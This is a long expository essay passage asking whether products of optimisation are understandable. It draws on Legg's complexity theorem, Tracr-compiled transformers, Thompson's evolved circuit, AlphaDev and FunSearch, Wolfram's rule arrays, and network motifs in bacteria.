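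### Does ability require complexity?

If a very capable system has to be complex, no choice of method could have kept it simple. People sometimes cite a theorem for this conclusion. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read the start of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. The theorem uses three definitions:

- The complexity of a sequence s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it.
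- The complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.
- A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake on it.

Legg proved that a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must be at least about that complex itself. Formally, there is a constant c such that, for every n, any predictor p that learns every sequence s with complexity K(s) ≤ n has K(p) > n − c.

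The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor p always gets wrong. We run p before any digits have appeared and make the first digit the opposite of its prediction. We choose each later digit by running p on all the digits so far and again taking the opposite. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and every prediction is wrong.

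A program can print this sequence, s, by running p and reversing each prediction. It needs only the shortest version of p and a few extra instructions of fixed length c, so K(s) is at most K(p) + c. Since p never learns s, if p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(s) must be greater than n. So K(p) + c > n, which is the theorem.

The theorem requires a complex predictor because the predictor must learn every sequence up to complexity n. A simple program can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever.

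The difficult sequences are also unlike most things people want to predict. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth digit. That predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 digits it would have to try about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. But it shows that the theorem's lower bound comes from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg's predictors also learn from the digits they read, so K(p) measures the learning method before it receives any data. In a neural network, that method corresponds more closely to the training program than to the trained weights.

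Complexity and legibility are different properties. A telephone directory is complex in the sense that no short rule generates it, but anyone can look up a name in it. Some very short programs, however, are hard to understand. One starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Anyone can identify and change each step, but nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1, although computers have confirmed it for every number up to 2⁷¹.

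Legg's paper shows that, once n is large enough, no consistent system of mathematical proof that can express the claim can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. Legg estimates that this limit is around n = 1,000. The result concerns a very general ability, so people may still be able to prove narrower facts about the same predictor, such as that it never predicts 1 after three zeros.

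### A written program inside a transformer

Cyc differs from a language model in medium, origin and content. Researchers can separate the medium from the origin by turning a human-written program into the weights of a neural network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this for transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Attention layers move information between positions, and the layers between them work on each position separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to these two kinds of layer. Tracr is a compiler that translates a RASP program into transformer weights that carry it out.

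One of the programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first marks each position with 1 if the letter is "x" and 0 otherwise, and calls the result "is_x". Each position then selects itself and all earlier positions and averages their marks. The program calls this average "frac_prevs". For the letters x, a, c, x, the compiled transformer computes:

| Letter | is_x | Weight on each position so far | frac_prevs |
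|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the attention layer gives each of the four positions a weight of one quarter. Two of them have a mark of 1, so the result is one half. The model keeps 14 numbers for each position: twelve that describe the input, plus is_x and frac_prevs. The model has four layers, but the first and last do nothing. Tracr includes them only because its transformers have to alternate between the two kinds of layer, starting with attention.

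This model passes all four tests. Every number has a name, and a person can work out by hand the output for a new string of its letters. To count "a" instead of "x", an editor only needs to change which letter the second layer looks for. The output can never be greater than 1, because it is an average of zeros and ones. A transformer made of matrices can therefore be as legible as a short program.

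But legibility also depends on how the numbers are arranged. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the list, and Lindner and colleagues point out that this makes the models unrealistically easy to read. Suppose the same author stored the sum and the difference of is_x and frac_prevs instead of the two values themselves, and adjusted the other weights to match. The model would hold the same information and give the same answers, but it would be harder to read because neither stored number would have a simple name.

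The example also provides little evidence about large systems, since the program has only three lines. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way. RASP cannot express the graded probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words.

The example also doesn't show that training would produce such a program. *Thinking Like Transformers* trained several transformers on tasks for which people had written RASP programs, and found that the programs helped predict how many layers a transformer would need. But *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the attention patterns of those transformers matched the written programs to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a sequence. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) warns that a task can have a short RASP program and still be hard for a transformer to learn.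 A large network starts with random weights and probably mixes many computations together before any of them becomes useful.

Lindner and colleagues also tested how training changes a compiled model. They kept its original weights fixed and trained one additional matrix to compress the list of numbers at each position. The letter-counting model needed only 6 numbers instead of 14 to do about as well as before. With 8, the compressed model dropped the information about letters other than "x", which the task didn't need. It mostly kept the important variables separate and stored the position information in superposition.

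A model that sorted numbers changed in a less expected way. The original program used a separate switch for each position a number could move to, but after training, the model seemed to use a single value whose size indicated the position. It still sorted almost perfectly. Training had penalised any departure from the original model's internal activity, yet the average similarity between the two models' layers was only about 0.8, where 1 means activity in the same direction.

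The program's content and medium were unchanged, so this difference came from the training. The new encoding wasn't especially hard to understand, and a programmer might have chosen it. But the original program no longer described the model correctly, and the researchers could locate the change only because they had the original to compare it with. Nobody has such an original for an ordinary trained network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to make compiled models more realistic by converting them into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones.

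### Restricting how a system is built

Even if a capable system has to learn its facts, its designers could restrict how it learns and stores them. Software security gives a reason to expect this to help. A programmer can easily write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that goes through a list once. But someone who downloads a program without knowing how it was written may have no practical way to tell whether it will ever stop. So the best way to get a secure program is to limit how people write it, rather than let them write it freely and inspect it afterwards.

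Rust's memory rules can prevent some errors in AI-written code, such as Bun's, just as they do in code written by people. If researchers had a similar restriction on learning, they could rule out some behaviours without knowing what every part of the learned system was for.

One possible restriction is to make the system store every concept in a fixed format. It might learn a billion concepts, too many for anyone to read, but researchers would know how it stored and used each one, so they could look up a concept like a record in a database. Nobody has yet built such a system with the abilities of a large language model. Some researchers have tried a milder restriction, training networks to keep most of their weights at zero.

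However, a fixed format may be hard to keep. The sorting model moved away from its original encoding even though the training penalised this. Cyc's builders had a similar problem without any training. They first assumed that one format, an expressive form of logic, would be enough for all of Cyc's knowledge, which Lenat and Marcus call a trap. The format could express almost anything, but the team never found a fast general method for reasoning with it. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they did it without a long chain of steps, and often added another module based on the answer. For a chemistry project, they gave Cyc a separate notation for chemical equations and a special method for balancing them. Additions like this made Cyc faster, but anyone who wanted to predict its answers had to understand more than the logic.

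## What do people find when they take apart artefacts made by automatic search?

An optimised artefact is anything whose structure was found by an automatic search for good performance. A small one is a better test of whether such a search produces unreadable structure than a language model, whose content alone would make it hard to read. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, made a small optimised artefact by using simulated evolution to wire a chip for one simple job.

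### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified all the settings.

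The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input against, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal took less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the lower tone lasted at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

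The search started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string's settings into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of strings chosen with a preference for high scores, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 random changes.

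The best of the first 50 circuits gave 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was roughly copying its input to its output, and the last errors disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. Some output signals along the way would have looked absurd to a digital designer, who uses each cell as a logic gate that is either fully on or fully off. Nothing in the search enforced this, so the circuits could also depend on in-between voltages and exact delays.

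Thompson used a form of ablation to find out which cells mattered. A program fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. A few of them had no chain of connections leading to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing those in the top-left corner did only slight damage, such as causing an occasional unwanted pulse. Fixing one in the bottom right did severe damage, although no other cell used its result. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) calls apparently unnecessary parts of the circuit essential, which fits the bottom-right cell but not the top-left ones.

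Any change in temperature shifted the frequency at which the output switched, but the circuit still worked perfectly within the 10-degree range that had occurred during the search. At 43 °C it made brief errors on the high tone, and at 23.5 °C it made them on the low tone. Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

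### What a closer analysis explained

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Layzell (1999) explained most of how the evolved circuit worked, using methods they compared to neuroscience as much as to engineering. A year earlier, Science Frontiers had reported that Thompson had no idea how the circuit worked.

The researchers began by drawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, each containing at least one loop in which a signal returns to where it started. It showed that a high input blocks every loop in A and B within 20 nanoseconds. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

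Next they tested the circuit on inputs it had never received during the search, including single pulses. A short pulse switched the output to high and a long one switched it to low, both within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. The circuit was therefore measuring how long its input stayed high, which is 0.5 milliseconds for the low tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the high one. But according to the diagram, nothing in the circuit should be changing during that time.

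Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it detected none. A computer simulation of the circuit couldn't tell the tones apart, and neither could a copy built from separate chips.

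The saved history of the search helped the researchers understand the circuit. The first ancestor that responded to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Similarly, when the input to the final circuit drops, part A starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse was, and parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. The researchers reproduced the conversion by B and C in simulation. It depends on precise delays in the signals leaving A. The puzzling unconnected cells are right next to the paths of those signals and fine-tune the delays.

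Thompson and Layzell could not explain how A retains the length of the pulse while it is inactive. They ruled out several mechanisms, including heat, and guessed that a stray electric charge slowly builds up or drains away. A reader of Hackaday's *on not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) questioned its mention of "quantum weirdness" because Thompson's paper doesn't refer to quantum mechanics. The 1999 analysis doesn't refer to quantum mechanics either.

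The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model, so someone who copies the settings cannot be sure of getting the same behaviour. Even without knowing how the circuit measures time, though, the researchers could largely rule out one fault, in which a circuit runs normally for a long time and then goes wrong because of its own internal dynamics. Each time the input goes high, all the gates reset to the same fixed state, so errors in them cannot build up from one cycle to the next. This is strong reassurance but not proof, because the unexplained effect in A survives the reset.

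### One task, two evolved solutions

Some of the difficulty came from physical effects that wiring diagrams leave out. Researchers know every rule of a simulated system, but they still may not be able to understand the result. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami evolved artificial genomes that direct the growth of a network of simulated nerve cells. They started from a handwritten genome whose network computed NAND, a function that is on unless both its inputs are on. They wanted to evolve a network that computed two NANDs from three inputs.

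Two separate runs succeeded. Hampton and Adami went through the first genome gene by gene and found that evolution had replaced the original method altogether. They had expected it to copy the existing genes and adapt the copies. The evolved network inverted each input and turned an output on if either inverted signal was on, which is equivalent to NAND. This took three time steps. The researchers had thought the minimum was four because they had overlooked that the output cells could do part of the calculation.

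The researchers wrote that they were "unable to describe" the second network's development and workings, although they could inspect every variable. They did establish that it used a different method from the first, because for one combination of inputs it gave the right answer with no active nerve cells in the tissue. Both runs had the same task, starting genome and mild penalty for large genomes, so an automatic search can produce either a readable or an unreadable solution under the same conditions.

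### Search results that experts could reuse

Some searches have produced results that people understood well enough to build on. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched for faster ways to sort short lists of numbers. It built programs one processor instruction at a time and was rewarded for sorting correctly with few instructions or in little time (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). Its program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its program for five numbers had 42 instead of 46.

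The researchers could explain one of the savings. Part of a standard method for sorting three numbers calculates the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so it is enough to take the smaller of A and B. This change saves one instruction wherever the same arrangement occurs. The new routines are now part of a widely used C++ library.

FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, searches for programs written in an ordinary programming language. A language model proposes changes to a short function, another program scores the results, and the best functions go back to the model for further changes. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. An eight-dimensional cap set is a collection of eight-digit strings, using only 0, 1 and 2, in which no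 three strings have digits that sum to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want the largest possible collection.

FunSearch found a cap set (a set of strings in which no three lie on a line) with 512 eight-digit strings, larger than any known before. A list of the strings would be 4,096 digits with no explanation, but the function that generated them was short enough to study. The researchers noticed that it checked whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from the two ends of a string, which helped them write a simpler description of the set by hand. In a related problem, the code treated certain groups of positions alike. The researchers confirmed that the solution had this symmetry and used it to construct solutions that had been out of reach.

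One reason these results were easier to read than Thompson's circuit is that a processor instruction does what its manual says, whereas the settings of Thompson's cells did not fully determine what the cells did. Experts also already knew the standard sorting methods, so they only had to explain a small departure from them. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Thompson's circuit had only 32 working cells. Nor does a small search space, since Mankowitz and colleagues compare the number of possible sorting programs to the number of possible games of chess.

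People also wrote the program that surrounds FunSearch's evolved function. That program adds strings one at a time and rejects any that would break the rule, while the evolved function only decides which string to try next. The output is therefore always a valid cap set, however strange the function is. FunSearch also favoured shorter functions, which left less to read. But the language model that proposed the functions is itself a learned system, and reading the functions doesn't explain how the model came up with them.

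### Wolfram's argument that search has no need of mechanisms

Stephen Wolfram, who has studied very simple programs since the 1980s, thinks readable results are the exception. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (August 2024), he replaces neural networks with systems simple enough to draw in full.

They are based on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram uses two of them:

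- Under rule 4, a cell will be black only if it is black now and both its neighbours are white.
- Under rule 146, a cell will be black if all three cells are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black.

In what Wolfram calls a rule array, each cell can follow either of two rules at each step, and these choices are the equivalent of a network's weights. One of his goals was an array in which the pattern growing from a single black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. The search switched the rule at one randomly chosen position at a time and kept the switch unless it made the result worse.

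A person can solve this with a single well-placed entry. If every cell follows rule 4, a lone black cell stays black forever. If that cell follows rule 146 once, at the fiftieth step, it turns white and no black cells remain. Wolfram's search easily found arrays that met the goal, but it didn't usually find this one. Most of the arrays it found produced intricate patterns that happened to end on time. The result was similar when he evolved arrays to compute a simple mathematical function. After 50,000 attempted changes, the answers were nearly right, but he could see no "identifiable mechanism". He could follow how his handmade arrays for other functions worked, but they were considerably larger than the ones the search found.

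Wolfram explains this by computational irreducibility, which means that no method can predict a process's outcome with much less work than running the process. He has long argued that even simple rules often produce irreducible processes. A search keeps whatever meets its goal, and he expects few of the mechanisms that meet it to be tidy. If he is right, people could trace every step of a trained system and still have no general explanation of why it works. He also thinks that forcing training to produce understandable systems would make them much less powerful.

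Wolfram's evidence that the arrays lack mechanisms is mainly how complicated they look. That is weak evidence, because Thompson's circuit also looked absurd until he and Layzell probed it. Wolfram expects the processes in his arrays to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. His essay also contains a counterexample. In another version of the survival task, he tested every possible change at each step and always made the best one. Starting from a uniform array, this search found a slow but "mechanical" solution. The outcome therefore depended on how he searched, although the same method got stuck on the mathematical function.

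An irreducible system can still have parts that people can name. The Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one, has clear steps, but no one has proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Irreducibility limits the use of shortcuts to predict what a system will do, but anyone with a copy of a network can still predict its output on a given input by running it.

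### Coarse descriptions of complicated behaviour

Wolfram says that even irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where a simpler description works. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld had already looked for such descriptions in cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that correctly predicted the blocks without using the individual cells. This method is called coarse-graining.

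One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is rule 146, which Wolfram later used in his arrays. It produces patterns that look random. They divided the row into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. Every three steps of rule 146 on the cells then match one step of rule 128 on the blocks, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black.

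This is exact because, under rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells above them were all black one step earlier. Those five require seven black cells a step before that, and the seven require nine, which is three whole blocks. A solid black stretch of five blocks therefore shrinks to three blocks after three steps, one after six, and none after nine. A reader can work this out without computing the rest of the pattern. For the same reason, a black block can never appear where there was none before.

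Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all block sizes up to seven and found no coarse descriptions for these 16, but no one has proved that none exist.

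The figure of 240 makes the method look more powerful than it is. Many of the rules were simple to begin with, and some of the coarse descriptions are nearly empty. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible, and they reduced it to rule 0, which turns every cell white. Their coarse description records only whether a block contains white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so after the first step the answer is always no. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) presents this as rule 110 becoming a much simpler, predictable system, but Israeli and Goldenfeld called the result trivial. Song and Grochow point out that every reduction to rule 0 works this way, and many of the new reductions they found were of this kind.

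Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed a better example. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The system as a whole is irreducible, but anyone who cares only about the digits can predict them easily and ignore the letters. So a system that is irreducible in its details can still have an accurate and useful description at a higher level. People have to check case by case whether a particular system has such a description and whether it covers what they want to know.

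### Are rule arrays a good model of trained networks?

Wolfram's essay starts with an ordinary neural network of about 100 weights, trained to reproduce a simple stepped curve, and then moves to cellular automata. He found the network's internal values hard to interpret too, so the change from weights to black and white cells is not what made his systems unreadable.

The tasks may be a bigger problem. Surviving for 50 steps is a single requirement that a huge number of arrays can meet, and it doesn't favour reusable parts. Language and images contain regularities that recur across many examples, so a network with a limited number of weights might do better by computing something once and reusing it. Méloux and colleagues found that their tiny networks had fewer possible interpretations when they learned several logic gates at once, which fits this idea, though their tasks were also very small.

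Selection sometimes produces orderly structure. Living cells contain small wiring patterns that recur, and some experiments with simulated evolution have produced modular networks. Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked modules, because nothing in his encoding favoured them.

If rule arrays are a good model of large trained networks, researchers who examine these networks should find few parts whose labels remain accurate when tested on new inputs. If structured data favours reusable parts, they should find many such parts, probably alongside a remainder that nobody can describe.

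## Why can parts of living cells be understood, although nobody designed them?

Biologists have worked out what many small parts of cells do, well enough to predict how they respond and to build working copies. This is surprising if, as Wolfram expects, searches that keep whatever works mostly produce tangled structure. Evolution is also such a search, and it has run for billions of years, so on that view living cells should be among the hardest systems to understand.

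### Evolution as a tinkerer

Jacob (1977) compared evolution to a tinkerer in *Evolution and Tinkering*, and Calcott thinks the comparison also fits software. A tinkerer may make a radio cabinet out of a broken chair, and natural selection can likewise only alter what already exists. Jacob's biological example was the lung. Some fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so over many generations pouches formed in the wall and grew into lungs.

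Tinkering can leave one part with several jobs. Blood clotting uses a chain of about ten proteins, each of which cuts the next at a specific point. Inflammation and one of the body's defences against infection use similar chains, and a fragment from one chain may act in another. Jacob wrote that biologists generally couldn't predict or even guess what such molecules would be like, and could only find and analyse them. But he thought that a system's properties can be explained by its parts, even if nobody could have deduced them from the parts beforehand.

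Other people have drawn that stronger conclusion. Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review*, remembers a talk by a biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an electrical engineer what it did. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for people to understand. The biologist thought organisms have the same problem. Wentworth used to think so too, about both organisms and neural networks. He changed his mind largely because of the biologist Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, which breaks the control circuits of cells into parts and explains what they do.

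### Counting the connections in a bacterium

The gut bacterium *E. coli* has genes for about 4,500 proteins, but it doesn't need all of them at once. For example, it makes the proteins that digest lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, which it prefers, is scarce. About 300 of its proteins are transcription factors, which respond to conditions such as starvation or damaged DNA by switching genes on or off. Some of those genes are for other transcription factors. If we draw an arrow from each transcription factor's gene to every gene it controls, we get a network.

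Alon used a map of this network with 424 nodes and 519 arrows. Each node is a gene, or a few neighbouring genes that the cell switches on and off together. Mutations can easily add or remove an arrow, so we might expect the arrows to look random if their pattern made no difference to the bacterium.

If each arrow were equally likely to land on any of the 424 nodes, it would have a 1 in 424 chance of landing on the node where it started, so 519 arrows should produce about 519/424 = 1.2 nodes that control themselves. For rare, independent events, the typical spread around the average is roughly the square root of that average, which is 1.1 here. The real network has 40 such nodes, which exceeds the average expected by chance by about 35 times the typical spread.

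A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs far more often than it does in comparable random networks. Another motif in *E. coli* is the feed-forward loop, in which a gene X controls a gene Y, and both control a third gene, Z. There are about 424³ ways to pick X, Y and Z in order. A loop needs three particular arrows, and in a random network each is present with probability of about 519/424². The expected number of loops in a random network is therefore about (519/424)³ = 1.8. Alon's book gives 1.7 ± 1.3, and the real network has 42.

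Apart from genes that control themselves, the network has almost no feedback loops, in which a chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, although random networks often have them. Signals therefore travel mostly in one direction, which makes the network easier to follow. Most nodes also have at most one other node controlling them.

A few of *E. coli*'s transcription factors, however, control a great many genes. A random network with the same uneven distribution of arrows would contain more feed-forward loops than one with its arrows placed entirely at random. The real network has even more, but the excess is smaller than the simple calculation suggests.

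### What a feed-forward loop does

The count shows that the wiring isn't random, but it doesn't show what the wiring is for. Each of the three arrows in a feed-forward loop either switches its target on or switches it off, so there are eight types of loop. Two of these types account for 80 per cent of the loops in *E. coli*. In one of the two, all the arrows switch their targets on. Suppose also that Z needs both X and Y.

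When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y at a steady rate. It also loses a fixed fraction a of its Y each minute, partly because the cell is growing and the protein becomes more dilute. The amount of Y therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off at a maximum, Y_max, where the losses equal the production:

Y(t) = Y_max · (1 − e^(−at))

Z starts when Y reaches some threshold K. Setting Y(t) equal to K and solving for t gives the delay:

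delay = (1/a) · ln(1 / (1 − K/Y_max))

If the cell loses Y at a rate of 0.03 per minute and the threshold is half the maximum, the delay is (1/0.03) · ln 2, or about 23 minutes. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive almost immediately. Z needs both X and Y, so it stops without a delay. With these numbers, signals of different lengths have the following effects:

| Length of signal | Highest level of Y, as a share of Y_max | How long Z is on |
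|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26% | not at all |
| 20 minutes | 45% | not at all |
| 30 minutes | 59% | 7 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 83% | 37 minutes |

The loop filters out brief signals and responds to lasting ones. This is useful to a bacterium, because making proteins takes a lot of energy and a brief signal may be a false alarm. The formula also predicts that repeated brief signals can trigger the loop. If ten-minute signals arrive with ten-minute gaps between them, Y doesn't disappear completely in the gaps, and the fourth signal pushes it past the threshold.

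Researchers have tested the basic prediction in living cells. *E. coli* controls its genes for digesting arabinose, another sugar, with a loop of this kind. When the signal appeared, these genes turned on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, which respond to the same signal without such a loop. When the signal disappeared, they turned off with no extra delay. Brief false signals in the bacterium's natural surroundings last about as long as the 20-minute delay.

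The same arrows can also have the opposite effect. If either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, Z starts at once and continues for a while after the signal ends, because some Y is left. *E. coli* has a loop like this for building flagella, the rotating tails it swims with. The flagella genes started without delay and continued for about an hour after the signal stopped, roughly how long the cell takes to build a flagellum's motor. When researchers deleted the gene for Y, the extra hour disappeared, as the explanation predicts.

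Biologists can therefore name the parts of these small loops, predict their behaviour and change them with the expected effect. To do this, they needed to know both the map of arrows and how Z combines its inputs. The map alone could not have distinguished the arabinose loop from the flagella loop, just as the outputs for four inputs could not distinguish the two exclusive-or networks.

Understanding single loops is more useful if they behave the same way once they are connected, and in one well-studied case they do. When the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* starves, it turns into a tough spore, a process that involves hundreds of genes. Several linked feed-forward loops switch these genes on in three waves, and the timing of the waves follows from what each loop does by itself.

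Other parts of the network are harder to understand. *E. coli* has groups of transcription factors that jointly control hundreds of genes, with many factors acting on each gene. To predict what such a group will do, a biologist would need to know the rule by which each gene combines its inputs. When Alon reviewed the evidence in 2007, nobody had measured most of these rules in any organism.

### Why reliable systems may need particular designs

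The feed-forward loop is one way to ignore brief signals, and evolution might have found others. But Alon's book describes tasks for which only a few designs seem to work, because a cell's parts are unreliable. A cell can easily have 20 per cent more receptors than usual, for example, and a simple detector's reading would then be 20 per cent too high.

The body has to control blood glucose despite this kind of variation. It keeps glucose at about 5 millimoles per litre over the long term, even when a person starts to eat more or exercise more. Beta cells in the pancreas produce insulin, a hormone that makes other cells take up glucose. The beta cells slowly multiply when glucose stays above 5 and slowly die off when it stays below 5.

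A simplified model shows how changes in the number of beta cells can keep glucose steady. Suppose the body removes glucose at a rate s · B · G, where G is the glucose level, B is the number of beta cells, and s is how strongly the body responds to insulin. If glucose enters the blood at a rate m, its level settles where m = s · B · G. With a fixed number of beta cells, a 20 per cent rise in m would raise glucose from 5 to 6 permanently. But if B keeps growing as long as G is above 5, glucose can settle only once it is back at 5, with 20 per cent more beta cells. If the body's response to insulin fell by half, the number of beta cells would double and glucose would return to 5.

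Engineers call this integral feedback, because the controlling quantity adds up the error over time. The final level doesn't depend on m or s, so nothing has to measure them or keep them constant. Wentworth reports that simpler mechanisms lack this advantage. He compares insulin to a price that cells all over the body respond to.

The explanation also accounts for one way the system fails. A mutant beta cell that wrongly sensed high glucose would multiply and could take over the tissue. One defence is for beta cells to die when they sense extremely high glucose. But if glucose really is that high, their death lowers insulin and raises glucose further, which kills more beta cells. According to Wentworth, Alon explains type 2 diabetes as this runaway process.

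Reliability can also explain parts that look like wasteful leftovers of tinkering. When a cell builds a protein, it has to choose the right molecule for each step from many similar ones. The right molecules stay attached longer, but at any moment about 1 per cent of the attached ones may be wrong. The cell then uses energy on a side reaction whose only apparent effect is to delay the next step. If 90 per cent of the wrong molecules and 10 per cent of the right ones fall off during the delay, the share of wrong ones drops to about 0.1 per cent. The energy makes the step hard to reverse, and without it the share would drift back to 1 per cent.

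These examples do not show how many other designs would have worked. *Design Principles of Regulatory Networks*, by Lim, Lee and Tang, describes a study that tried to find out by listing every possible network of three nodes. The task was adaptation, in which the output responds to a change in the input and then returns to its earlier level, as our eyes do when we step into sunlight. Three nodes can have nine links, counting links from a node to itself, and each link can be positive, negative or absent, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. About 16,000 of them connect the input to the output. The researchers simulated each of those 16,000 with many reaction rates and checked how often it adapted.

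Only two families of networks adapted reliably. In one, a node builds up in response to the error and pushes the output back, much as the beta cells do. In the other, a kind of feed-forward loop, the input drives the output directly and also suppresses it through a second path. The study could not cover much larger networks because the number of possibilities grows too quickly with size. But a biologist who finds a circuit that adapts has two likely explanations to check instead of thousands.

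If few designs work, the same ones should evolve repeatedly, and some evidence suggests that they have. Different species often control similar genes with feed-forward loops, but the transcription factors in those loops are usually unrelated from one species to another, so the species probably didn't inherit the loops from a shared ancestor.

Jacob had expected tinkerers who face the same problem to reach different solutions. His example was eyes, which evolved many times and use at least three optical principles. Octopus and human eyes both have lenses and work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in humans. Someone who knew how light behaves could explain the lens without knowing the animals' ancestry. The direction of the cells depends on what each lineage started with. Convergence may therefore make the general design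 of an organ or a circuit readable, while many of its details have only a historical explanation.

### How much of a whole cell can people explain?

A textbook contains mechanisms that somebody has already worked out, so Alon's examples may come from the parts of biology that are easiest to understand. The maps he used may have a similar bias, because simple connections are easier to detect than loops and complicated combinations. A mechanism that nobody has explained may also turn out to be simple, but explained examples alone can't show how common simple mechanisms are.

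Asking what every gene in a whole cell does is more informative. Hutchison and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, removed as many genes as they could from a bacterium that already had few, while keeping it growing at a reasonable rate. They were left with 473 genes and did not know the specific function of 149, almost a third. They knew the general function of some of these, for example that the protein carried something across the cell membrane, but not what it carried.

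The researchers knew the cell's complete genetic sequence and had shown by ablation that the cell needed nearly all of its genes to survive or grow well, but they still didn't know why it needed them. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with the transistors of the 6502 chip.

Later work has reduced the number of unexplained genes. By 2019, biologists had compared the genes with those of other organisms and reconstructed most of the cell's chemical reactions. About 90 of the 493 genes in a slightly larger version of the cell still had no clear function. That is nearly a fifth of the genes in one of the simplest cells that can grow in a laboratory.

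The smaller cell also divided irregularly, producing cells of very different shapes and sizes, which its makers had not planned. In *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, Pelletier and colleagues (2021) found that putting back 19 genes restored a normal appearance. They narrowed these down to seven that had to be present together. Only two of the seven were known cell-division genes, so the researchers could fix the problem but couldn't explain how most of the genes helped.

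These results are less favourable than those for the feed-forward loop, but they don't suggest that cells are opaque. Researchers could name the function of about two thirds of the genes in 2016 and about four fifths a few years later. The genes with unknown functions matter most when someone wants to rule out a behaviour, because nobody can be sure what a cell will never do while it depends on dozens of them.

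### Are motifs designs or by-products?

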